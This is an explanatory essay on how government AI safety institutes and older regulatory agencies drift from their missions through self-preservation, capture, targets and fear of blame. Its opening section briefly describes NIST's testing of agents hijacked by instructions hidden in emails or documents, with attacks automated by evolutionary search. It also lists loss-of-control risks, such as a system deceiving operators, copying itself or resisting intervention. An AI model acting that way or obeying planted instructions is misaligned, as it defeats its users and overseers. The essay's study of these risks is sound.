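# Mission Drift and Self-Preservation in AI Safety Agencies

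## What are AI safety institutes, and what were they created to do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without legal power to make companies do anything. Britain launched the first one in November 2023 at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States also announced its own. Several other countries followed within about a year. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before 2023, governments had almost no way to check for themselves what those models could do.

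Governments created earlier agencies for the environment, food and nuclear power to guard against what were then new dangers. Officials in some of them came to favour the agency's survival, figures that were easy to defend and avoiding blame. This drift is riskier for an AI institute than for most agencies because AI changes so quickly. Nobody in 2023 could have listed every danger to look for in 2026. Staff who keep testing only for the dangers identified at the founding can look busy and competent while missing a more important new one.

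### What an institute does

Most of an institute's work starts when a company gives it access to a model, often before public release. The staff then try to find out what the model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, in which staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They then tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, while it worked in the replica. In a typical attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or a document, and the agent follows it as if the user had typed it. The staff also automated the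 attacks with an evolutionary search, which finds attacks and improves them. The effort the search needs to break a model is a rough measure of how secure that model is.

Companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from trying to break a model's safeguards. NIST's agreements with the leading AI companies waive those terms. They also give its testers access to models before and after release, and provide for both sides to share results in confidence. Outsiders can't check the findings that are kept confidential.

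The other jobs are research, advice and help with standards. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and its own staff study questions such as how people could keep control of an AI system whose aims are slightly wrong. Its advice can go directly to the prime minister, as in the letter its directors published in November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The American institute chairs a taskforce on AI and national security that includes the National Security Agency and the energy and homeland security departments. It also writes guidance for other testers. One draft, on which NIST is taking public comments until February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help.

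### The founding purposes

The clearest founding text is the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in which ministers gave the new body the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly or unexpectedly. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, explained the wording by calling ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" and saying that people had been surprised by a technology they had created.

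Under that mission came three functions, which were to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic safety research and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The government expected early tests to cover four areas:

- abilities that could help criminals or attackers, for example in hacking or in biology and chemistry
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and harm to democracy
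- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, where a system deceives its operators, copies itself or resists attempts to intervene

Ministers added that the list would probably grow.

Preventing surprise is an unusual and demanding goal for an agency. An institute told to test for biological weapons can run the tests and report the results, but preventing surprise requires looking for things nobody has asked about, and success may leave little to show. The same paper also set out commercial aims. Ministers wanted the institute to make Britain a global hub for safety research and, by making AI safer, to "pave the way for increased adoption". Helping the AI economy is therefore not, by itself, a departure from the institute's founding purpose.

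Another aim was independence from the companies. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers said they wanted to ensure that developers were not "marking their own homework". The institute's first task was to prepare tests for the powerful models that ministers expected in 2024.

The American institute's original role was more practical. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that under President Biden it was a testing ground for new models and worked with companies on evaluation and standards, and that both parties thought it important. Its character reflects its home at NIST, which works out how to measure things and then persuades industry to adopt the methods.

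Leaders of Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were among those who joined the British and the Americans at Bletchley in a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore then set up institutes, and the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) names the British one as their model. The four countries put their institutes in different kinds of organisation: a state agency that promotes information technology in Japan, a public electronics research institute in South Korea, a university research centre in Singapore and the industry ministry in Canada.

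The EU's AI Office is an exception because it is a regulator that also tests models. It belongs to the European Commission and enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models.

### How an institute differs from a regulator

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules. A food inspector can close a kitchen, and a nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut until the operator fixes a fault. By contrast, an AI safety institute that finds a fault can tell the company, tell ministers or publish its findings.

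In 2023, the UK government said plainly that its institute would not be a regulator, decide what the rules should be or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. It also said that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and that nobody should read its evaluations as a pass or a fail. Ministers had a decent technical reason for that last restriction. A test can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but failing to find a danger may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

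Regulators can usually demand documents and entry, but the British institute relies on voluntary access. The leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce that preceded it priority access to their systems, and the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. Because companies can withdraw this access, the institute's staff know they have to stay on reasonable terms with the people whose products they examine.

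An AI safety institute has no licences to defend in court and no approvals that might later embarrass it, so some of the pressures on regulators should be weaker. But it depends more on goodwill than a regulator does. Both have budgets that somebody else controls, and both deal with an industry that knows more than they do. These similarities seem enough to make the regulators' record worth studying, with some care about which parts apply to institutes.

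### Legal basis, money and staff

The British AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham scrapped in his first week as prime minister in July 2026, as *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) recounts. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the functions that the Cabinet Office took over, and the official government page for the institute confirms the move. Accounts still differ on which department houses the institute, largely because of its own website, where the footer beneath the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell still named the old department at the end of November.

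| | British institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Legal basis | Government policy paper of 2023, no statute | Executive action; no statute of its own as of June 2026 |
| Parent department | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £66 million a year (about $89 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million at the start (March 2024) |
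| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | No headcount in NIST's March 2026 briefing |
| Powers | Tests models that companies agree to share; no say over release | Tests models under agreements with companies |

The American institute has changed its name twice, most recently after a presidential order of September 2026. The order directed agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The institute's current official page is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would put the institute into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

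The budget row should be read with some suspicion. Britain is often said to spend about six or eight times as much as the United States on these bodies. The British figure is fairly reliable because the AI Security Institute itself gives it as £66 million per financial year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million equals $161 million. The American figure of $10 million comes from a wiki entry, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and is the institute's initial budget from March 2024. These figures put British spending at nearly nine times American spending. The American budget would have to be about $11 million for the ratio to be eight, and about $15 million for it to be six.

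So the ratio depends almost entirely on a small, old American figure. The comparison is also inexact because other parts of NIST evaluate AI systems on separate budgets. The British figure is about to change too, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the additional £120 million without giving the period it covers. If the government spread it over four years, the British total would be about £96 million a year. Britain clearly spends several times more, but the figures don't support a more exact ratio.

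In 2023 the British government promised to keep up the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could demonstrate a continued need for the money. That's a sensible rule for public spending, but it also gives the people who look for dangers an ongoing reason to show that they are indispensable.

### Mission drift, redirection, self-preservation and capture

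People use these terms loosely, but the problems they describe need different remedies. Suppose a country sets up an institute and orders its forty testers to look for unexpected dangers. Five years later, all forty run the same hacking test on every new model. This could have happened in several ways.

Perhaps nobody chose this change. The hacking test gave clean results within a week, so managers hired more people who could run it, and each year's plan copied the one before. This is mission drift, a lasting shift in an agency's work away from its founding purpose without an open decision to change that purpose.

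Perhaps a new minister told the director to work only on hacking, which the staff may have hated. That would be political redirection, a change of purpose or conduct that elected leaders or their appointees impose.

Or perhaps the open-ended work irritated a large AI company, which hinted that it might stop sharing its models. Without models, the agency would have nothing to test and would soon lose its budget, so the director dropped the work. That is self-preservation, which means choosing what protects the agency's budget, powers, access or standing over what serves its purpose.

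In the last version, the testers came from the AI companies, hope to work for them again, and see most questions as the companies do. They chose the hacking test because the companies' models already do well on it, and a good result from a government laboratory helps sales. This is regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The term is older than AI institutes, and people apply it to the institutes even though most aren't regulators.

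Self-preservation and capture are the hardest pair to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the institute does what the companies want. If the law guaranteed access to every model, a director who was only protecting the institute would restart the open-ended work, while a captured director wouldn't see the point of it. Real cases will mix these motives, and a series of small, unannounced self-protective choices can add up to mission drift.

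### When a change of mission is legitimate

An institute that never changed would also be failing. The UK government said from the start that its institute would adjust its activities within its headline mission. New tests and teams count as adaptation rather than mission drift as long as they serve the same purpose, and an institute with a mission to minimise surprise almost has to add them.

Ministers and legislatures are entitled to change an agency's purpose, since an agency that could refuse would answer to nobody. But they should do it openly, give reasons that others can check, and say who, if anyone, will watch the risks the agency is giving up. Britain's renaming of its institute met at least the first of these standards. The technology secretary announced it in a speech and explained the reasoning in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). A change that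 meets all three standards can still be a mistake, because being open about dropping a risk doesn't reduce it.

By that standard, the forty testers could properly have ended up working on hacking if there had been evidence that the danger from hacking was growing fastest, a public decision to concentrate on it, and probably a few colleagues still free to study other dangers.

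## Why do agencies come to protect themselves?

Few people join a public agency to defend its budget. But officials depend on outsiders for money, legal authority, information and cooperation, and sooner or later someone threatens to withhold one of these. Most theories of self-preservation start from this dependence but disagree about whose support officials need most and what they give up to keep it.

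### Buying support

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) for his book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor river basin in the American South. Private power companies fought it in court, and its leaders worried that local people would see it as an intruder from Washington. So they promised to work through the valley's existing institutions. In farming, this meant the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation of mostly better-off farmers.

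Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to head off a threat. The leaders of a new agency need allies, so they give a strong local group a real say over part of the programme. People from that group take the jobs there and decide in practice what the programme is for. The rest of the agency then has to defend their choices, because losing the allies would endanger everything else. At the TVA, the farming staff opposed a federal scheme for poor tenant farmers, and the authority gave up its policy of keeping a broad strip of public land around its reservoirs. In exchange, farm leaders defended the TVA in Washington, which helped protect its electricity business.

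The bargain worked, at least as measured by survival, since the TVA still exists and grew into the country's largest electric utility. *Power Plays*, a later history of the same years from SUNY Press, gives more weight to open conflict and "ruthless domination", so the exchange may have been less friendly than Selznick's term suggests. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and Lancaster, 2015) recounts that fifty years after his book came out, Selznick was still warning against letting co-optation compromise "too many" of an organisation's goals, which suggests he accepted that it would compromise some.

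If Selznick was right, an agency makes its damaging bargains early, when it has little outside support. The first signs would be whom it hires and which subjects its staff stop raising. For an AI safety institute, the obvious group to co-opt is the companies whose models it needs access to.

### Growing old

The political scientist Marver Bernstein thought regulators were at their best in their early years. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described four phases in a regulator's life. First, reformers campaign, often for decades, until Congress passes a law. Next, the young commission's staff attack the problem with energy but little experience, just as the public loses interest and while the industry's lawyers remain involved every day. In maturity, officials rely on precedent and come to see themselves more as the industry's managers than as its police. In old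 age, they mostly protect the existing order, including their own place in it.

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs explained how bureaus age by looking at who stays in them. He argued that zealots and advocates of a cause usually start a new bureau, and that its fast growth attracts ambitious people. When growth slows, promotions become scarce. The most ambitious people leave, and many of those who remain become what Downs called conservers, who mainly want to keep what they have. The bureau also accumulates rules, and its leaders become more willing to change its formal goals to keep it going.

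Both accounts predict that a new agency will do its most adventurous work first and run into trouble when hiring slows. Bernstein's phases are rather too tidy, though. He drew them from a handful of American commissions, and they don't explain why some agencies decline in a few years while others recover under a new head.

### Guarding the core job

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that most agency heads care more about autonomy than about having the largest possible budget, which economists had often assumed was their goal. He used "autonomy" to mean having a clear job, few rivals for it and little interference from outside. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, resisted giving the FBI responsibility for drug enforcement, although it would have brought more money and agents, because he feared that the work would corrupt them.

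Autonomy depends on turf, the set of tasks that other agencies recognise as the agency's own. Staff become good at certain tasks and come to think of them as the mission. This makes the agency efficient but also makes unfamiliar assignments look like threats. Managers then refuse such assignments, understaff them or let another agency have them. They are wary of joint projects for the same reason. Wilson wrote that a typical agency "will resist taking on new tasks that seem incompatible with its dominant culture".

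*Beyond Agency Core Mission* (Lee, 2016) examines the effects of an agency's focus on its core mission. That mission usually covers only some of the duties Congress has given the agency, and its goals tend to be ones that fit together easily. Concentrating on them helps staff build expertise and spend less time balancing conflicting aims. But the core mission tends to stay the same while the problems change, and duties outside it can go unattended until there is a crisis.

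If Wilson is right, a new agency will do excellent work on its founding tasks and weak work on any that arrive later. This could happen even in an agency with high morale, honest staff and no hostile companies to deal with, so Wilson's is the most worrying of these accounts for a body whose job is to prevent surprises.

### Reputation and its audiences

Wilson looked mainly at what officials want. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked at what other people believe about them, most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An organisational reputation, in this theory, is what an agency's several audiences believe about its competence, aims and conduct. It has four sides:

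- **performative:** whether the agency gets results
- **moral:** whether its aims and methods are decent, and whether it protects the people it should
- **technical:** whether its staff have the necessary expertise
- **procedural:** whether they follow the proper rules in reaching decisions

The audiences include politicians, companies, professional bodies and journalists, and they rarely want the same thing. If an institute's scientists want another month to check a worrying result, outside researchers will respect the delay, but a minister who needs an answer before a model's release may conclude that the institute is useless. Its director has to decide which side of the institute's reputation to protect, and with which audience. Over time, according to Carpenter, officials pay most attention to the audiences that can do them the most good or harm, and to whichever side of their reputation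 is in danger.

So a new agency will probably behave inconsistently. The same director might defy a company one month and placate it the next, depending on who is watching. Much of officials' concern with targets and blame also comes from concern about reputation.

### Is it really self-preservation?

Two simpler explanations compete with these. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires regulation and has it run for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few companies and costs each customer very little, so the companies organise, offer politicians votes and money, and get the rule, while the customers hardly notice. Stigler tested the idea on state limits on the weight of lorries and on the licensing of occupations.

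Bernstein argued that regulators gradually come to serve the industry as they age, while Stigler thought they usually serve it from the start. An AI safety institute has less to offer companies than Stigler's regulators did, since it can't fix prices or refuse a competitor a licence. Companies might still want to capture it if customers treated its tests as a seal of approval, or if governments later turned the tests into rules that only the largest companies could afford to meet.

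In the principal-agent view, politicians are in charge of agencies. Legislators and ministers (the principals) hand work to officials (the agents) because they lack the time and expertise to do it themselves. The officials know more about the work than the politicians and may want something different, so politicians set procedures in advance (ex ante control) and check the results afterwards (ex post control). If these controls work, an agency that abandons part of its mission may be obeying its new principals. Reforming the agency wouldn't fix this kind of political redirection.

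A single hypothetical case makes the theories easier to compare. Testers find an unexpected danger in a leading company's model. The danger falls outside their usual tests, the company disputes the finding, and the minister would prefer good news about AI.

| Account | What officials would probably do | What would change their conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Soften the finding to keep the company's cooperation | Another way to get access to models |
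| Life cycle | Pursue it in the early years, ignore it in later ones | Renewed growth, new staff or a scandal |
| Autonomy and turf | Leave it to somebody else | A team whose core job is new dangers |
| Reputation | Publish if the most important audiences would admire it | A shift in which audience matters most |
| Capture | Bury it if it hurts established companies | A change in who gains from the agency's work |
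| Principal-agent | Follow the minister's wishes | A new minister |

One such case would rarely show which theory is right, because several of them predict silence. The timing of a change is more informative. If the work changes within months of an election and nothing else has happened, politicians are the most likely cause. A slow change under the same minister suggests turf or ageing. Models that anyone can download provide another test, because an institute can study them without the developer's permission. If staff are blunt about those models but gentle about the ones they need permission to study, they are probably protecting their access. However, Stigler would expect much the same pattern wherever the established companies are the ones that keep their models closed.

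### Do agencies have reason to fear abolition?

Scholars long believed that government agencies almost never ceased to exist, which would make self-preservation odd behaviour. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman provided the best-known evidence in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He found that 148 (85%) of the 175 organisations within the US government's executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973.

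By contrast, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had disappeared by the end of that period, based on the government's official directory. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Most of the gap comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman compared two snapshots fifty years apart, so a body that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither. This misses many closures, because many agencies are short-lived. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that 54% lasted no more than twelve years. Only 16 of them still existed in 2007. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, where agencies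 may be less likely to be closed, and admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

Lewis's definition of termination, by contrast, raises the figure. He counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and functions together, even when some of its staff and work carried on elsewhere. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission, for instance, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The 59% therefore measures how often an organisation loses its identity, which happens more often than its work stops. Lewis also excluded advisory bodies and research institutions, so the figure doesn't estimate the odds that an AI safety institute will be terminated.

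Even so, officials have good reason to worry. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs when the Bureau of Mines closed in 1995, according to Boin and colleagues. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination is about 67% higher when the president is from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created, and that agencies with a statute face roughly half the risk of those without one. The party that created an agency may also close it. Democrats founded Roosevelt's agencies, and a Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of those that were terminated.

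The risk of closure also changes with age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) studied the agencies created since 1946 and found that the risk rises at first and peaks about five years after creation. Downs had believed that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die", which would make the first year the most dangerous. Carpenter and Lewis argue that the peak comes later because news about an agency is rare and usually bad, and closing one is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned enough. The British and American AI institutes will reach that age around the end of 2028.

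Like an AI safety institute, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and the Office of Technology Assessment mainly produced information, and both were abolished. Some members of Congress disliked the bureau's forecasts of cotton prices, and its survey of a community in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives on racial grounds. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it, as Lewis recounts. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. The Republicans said closing it would save money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many of them resented its expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. An AI safety official who remembered that case might hesitate to investigate a danger that the institute's founders hadn't listed.

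Allies can help an agency survive. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) compares the Office of Technology Assessment with three other agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress succeeded in closing the Office and two of the others. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes partly to its active network of supporters. Officials who cultivate allies are therefore responding sensibly to a real threat, just as the TVA's leaders were.

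### The case for caring about reputation

Concern for reputation can also make an agency better at its job. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety while the company pressed for approval. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The episode made the FDA famous for protecting patients, and Carpenter argues that this reputation helped its officials demand much more from drug companies in the following decades. They also had a strong motive to keep earning it.

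A good reputation can also protect officials from politicians. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) summarises Carpenter's earlier account of how the leaders of the US Post Office won supporters in both parties in the early twentieth century. This support let them start and promote programmes that elected politicians hadn't asked for and didn't at first want. Having several different audiences is part of the protection, since an agency that answers to only one clientele is close to being captured by it.

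An institute's reputation depends on what its audiences can see, and they notice false alarms but seldom notice dangers that nobody looked for. An institute could therefore earn a good reputation for careful, accurate tests while missing the dangers it was set up to catch. Concern for reputation would do more to keep the institute to its mission if outsiders valued early warnings that later proved wrong, but it isn't clear that many do.

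Bertelli and Busuioc accept that reputation can improve policy, but object to its effect on democracy. They argue that politicians suffer politically when they challenge an admired agency, so they check its work less often and attach fewer conditions when they give it new tasks. Meanwhile, its officials bargain with professional bodies, companies and other groups that voters never chose. It also becomes hard to tell whether an agency has real expertise or is only believed to have it. In the worst case, the agencies with the strongest reputations escape supervision altogether.

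This objection is serious for a regulator that can close a factory, but less so for an AI safety institute, whose staff can't block a model's release however much people admire them. The point about mistaken belief in expertise applies more strongly to the institutes than to most regulators, because the institutes share many of their results with companies in confidence. Ministers and voters who can't see those results have to rely on an institute's reputation, and they could keep relying on it for years after the institute stopped deserving it.

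## How do targets and fear of blame displace the mission?

Officials can lose sight of their agency's mission even when nobody is threatening the agency. They follow its rules or meet its targets, and gradually stop asking what the rules and targets were for. Social scientists call this goal displacement, which means treating a rule, procedure or target as if it were the goal it was meant to serve. Fear of blame makes it worse, because an official who followed the rules and met the targets is hard to criticise.

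### When the rule becomes the goal

The classic account is a 1940 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large organisation needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them with steady promotion. As a safety margin, it encourages more devotion to the rules than the work strictly requires. Staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases that the people who wrote them never imagined. The office then fails in these unusual cases because of the same habits that make it efficient in ordinary ones, and Merton thought that few insiders ever fully notice this.

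His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that going to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on an American ship, with an American expedition, to a base on land that Americans claimed. The bureau had a reason, since counting the base as American soil would have meant taking sides on an international question. But the residence rule presumably existed to check that applicants had a real tie to the country, and it was hard to doubt that Balchen had one.

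Merton gave examples, not measurements, so his essay can't show how common the problem is. The officials he describes also take years to become so attached to their rules. Two economists later showed that displacement can begin on the first day, among staff who aren't attached to any rule.

### Counting half the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They had in mind the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured.

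A safety inspectorate has much the same problem. Let *I* be the hours its staff spend on routine inspections, which their managers count, and *S* the hours they spend searching for new hazards, which nobody can count. Staff receive a fixed wage plus a reward of *a* for each counted hour. The effort costs them *C(I + S)*, so an hour of searching is exactly as tiring as an hour of inspecting. Leaving out the fixed wage, they choose their hours to maximise:

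*aI − C(I + S)*

Moving one hour from searching to inspecting takes no extra effort and earns staff an extra *a*. So if *a* is even slightly above zero, they move every hour and *S* falls to zero. If *a* is zero, they don't mind how they divide their time and will do as their managers ask. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly, so staff still work for a fixed wage. They prove that when the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus.

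A prediction of zero is too extreme for most agencies, because their staff care about the purpose of their work. A small extension of the model allows for that. Suppose a team has 100 hours a month, an inspection takes two hours, and the value of the month's work to the public is √(*I × S*). That value is highest when the team does inspection and search in equal amounts, and zero when it does only one of them. The staff want to maximise that value plus a reward of *k* for each counted hour, so *k* measures how much the reward matters to them compared with the purpose.

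| Reward (*k*) | Hours inspecting | Hours searching | Inspections reported | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 28 | 36 | 45 |
| 1 | 85 | 15 | 43 | 35 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 47 | 22 |
| 5 | 99 | 1 | 50 | 10 |

As the reward grows, the number of inspections doubles and the value of the work falls by four-fifths. Someone who read only the monthly reports would think the team had never done better. The number of inspections is a defensible metric, meaning one that is easy to count and justify to outsiders but is a poor measure of whether the agency is serving its purpose. The number of models an AI safety institute has tested could easily become a defensible metric too.

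Few agencies pay staff per inspection, but promotion, praise and next year's budget can all depend on the number of inspections. The model works the same way for any reward.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If inspectors find most new hazards during routine visits, rewarding visits may also lead them to find more hazards. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer does best to separate the tasks, giving the measurable ones to some workers and the unmeasurable ones to others, so that rewards for the first group don't draw the second away from its work. In the example, a few people would only search for new hazards, and their careers wouldn't depend on the number of inspections.

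### Avoiding blame

Targets reward staff for what managers can see, but the fear of being blamed for what the public can see often has more force. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. So politicians keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the problem to somebody else or rush to join the popular side. They may even give up discretion that could have won them credit. For example, a politician who ties pensions to a formula gives up the credit for a generous increase to avoid having to defend a small one.

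Weaver was writing about politicians, but officials face the same problem because they work for politicians. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, which found that seeing performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. Managers in that position have much more reason to avoid bad figures than to achieve excellent ones.

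Blame avoidance means acting to reduce the chance of being held responsible for harm, whether or not the harm becomes less likely. In *The Blame Game*, Hood sorts it into three kinds, according to whether people change their account of events, the division of responsibility, or the policy itself.

The easiest way for an agency to avoid blame is to change the story it tells the public. In October 2007, two years after fierce criticism of its response to Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency called a press briefing about wildfires in California. It gave so little notice that no reporters came, and its own employees asked the questions.

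Dividing up responsibility takes more planning. Hood calls such methods "agency strategies", and Times Higher Education's *The Blame Game* describes them as ways of shifting responsibility. The British government made the Prison Service a separate executive agency in 1993. After prisoners escaped from two high-security prisons, the home secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed the agency's head, Derek Lewis, in 1995. Howard argued that ministers answered for policy and Lewis for operations. Officials can also shift blame by handing a hard decision to a contractor or an expert panel.

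The last kind affects the mission most, because officials choose a policy that is easy to defend. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a rule that its crews should put out every fire by 10 a.m. the next day. Whatever the motive, the rule protected rangers, since nobody could accuse a ranger who obeyed it of letting a fire spread. But decades of putting out small fires left more fuel in many forests for large ones, and the service dropped the rule in the 1970s.

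Hood thinks blame has some value, because it can help establish who is responsible for what. Agencies under pressure also don't always respond defensively. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined how six British systems for regulating risk dealt with demands for openness. Only three came under much pressure, and the organisations in those three responded in different ways, though preventing blame was part of the overall pattern. Three systems are a small sample for drawing conclusions about agencies in general.

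### Too strict or too lenient?

Fear of blame makes some officials strict and others lenient, depending on which of their mistakes people can see.

An official who decides whether to allow a new product can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something useful. Let *H* be the harm to the public from approving a dangerous product and *U* the loss from blocking a useful one. If *p* is the probability that the product is dangerous, the expected harm from approving it is *pH* and the expected loss from blocking it is *(1 − p)U*. Blocking is the better choice when *p* is greater than *U/(U + H)*. If *H* is 90 and *U* is 10, the official should block any product with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

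Now suppose that approving a dangerous product would also bring the official public disgrace, which feels like an extra loss of 100, while nobody would ever hear about a useful product that stayed off the market. The official now weighs a loss of 10 from blocking a useful product against 190 from approving a dangerous one, so the threshold for blocking drops to 5%. If a hundred products each have a 7% chance of being dangerous, the official blocks them all, even though the public loses 930 on average from blocking them and would lose only 630 (seven dangerous products at 90 each) from approving them.

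Now suppose instead that the harm takes twenty years to appear and nobody can trace it to the decision, but companies complain loudly whenever the official blocks a good product. The complaints add 50 to the official's loss from blocking a good product, bringing it to 60, against 90 for approving a dangerous one. The threshold for blocking rises to 40%, so products with a 25% chance of being dangerous now get through. Approving a hundred of them means an average loss to the public of 2,250, compared with 750 if they were blocked.

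| What brings blame | Official blocks when the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Neither error | 10% |
| Approving something dangerous | 5% |
| Blocking something useful | 40% |

An agency will therefore tend to be too strict when harm comes quickly and has obvious victims, and the people who would have benefited don't know what they missed. Drug approval is the usual example, since a patient injured by a new drug can name it, but one who died waiting often didn't know which drug would have helped. An agency will tend to be too lenient when harm is slow or hard to trace and the companies it restrains are organised and vocal. In both cases, the bias arises because blame adds proportionally more weight to one error than to the other. If it doubled the weight of both, the official would compare 20 with 180 and the threshold would still be 10%.

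An AI safety institute can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The false alarm is more visible, and the company concerned can complain to a minister the same day. That should make an institute too reluctant to raise alarms until a disaster happens, and quite possibly too quick to raise them just afterwards.

### Keeping the critics quiet

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), the economist Clare Leaver worked out how a company could deliberately produce this kind of leniency without paying a bribe. The economist George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who pacify companies because they hope to work for them later. The regulators in Leaver's model have no such plans and want to do a good job, but they also want people to think they are competent.

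The model has three players: a regulator, a company, and an evaluator, who could be a future employer or the regulator's professional peers. The regulator studies imperfect evidence about the company's costs, then makes a tough or a generous decision. A tough decision is right if costs are low, and a generous one if they are high, but only the company knows its costs. The company announces in advance that it will "squawk", or complain in public, if the regulator is tough when its costs are high, and otherwise say nothing.

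Some made-up numbers show why this works. Suppose half of all regulators read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 60% of the time. The evaluator can't tell which kind a regulator is, so begins with a 50% belief that she is one of the able ones. If all regulators follow their evidence, Bayes' rule gives the evaluator's belief after each decision:

- after a tough decision that was right, 60%
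- after a tough decision that was wrong, 20%
- after a generous decision, still 50%, because nobody finds out whether it was right

If an able regulator's evidence favours a tough decision and she makes it, she can expect the evaluator's belief that she is able to average 56% (60% nine times in ten, and 20% the other time), compared with 50% if she is generous. A less able regulator in the same position can expect only 44% from being tough, so being generous protects her reputation. If she cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes be generous even when her evidence favours toughness. She won't do it every time, because if all less able regulators did, evaluators would treat toughness as proof of ability, and the less able would want to be tough again.

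The bias comes entirely from the one-sided complaints. If somebody publicised only the generous mistakes, weaker regulators would become too tough. If all mistakes became public, or none did, the bias would disappear.

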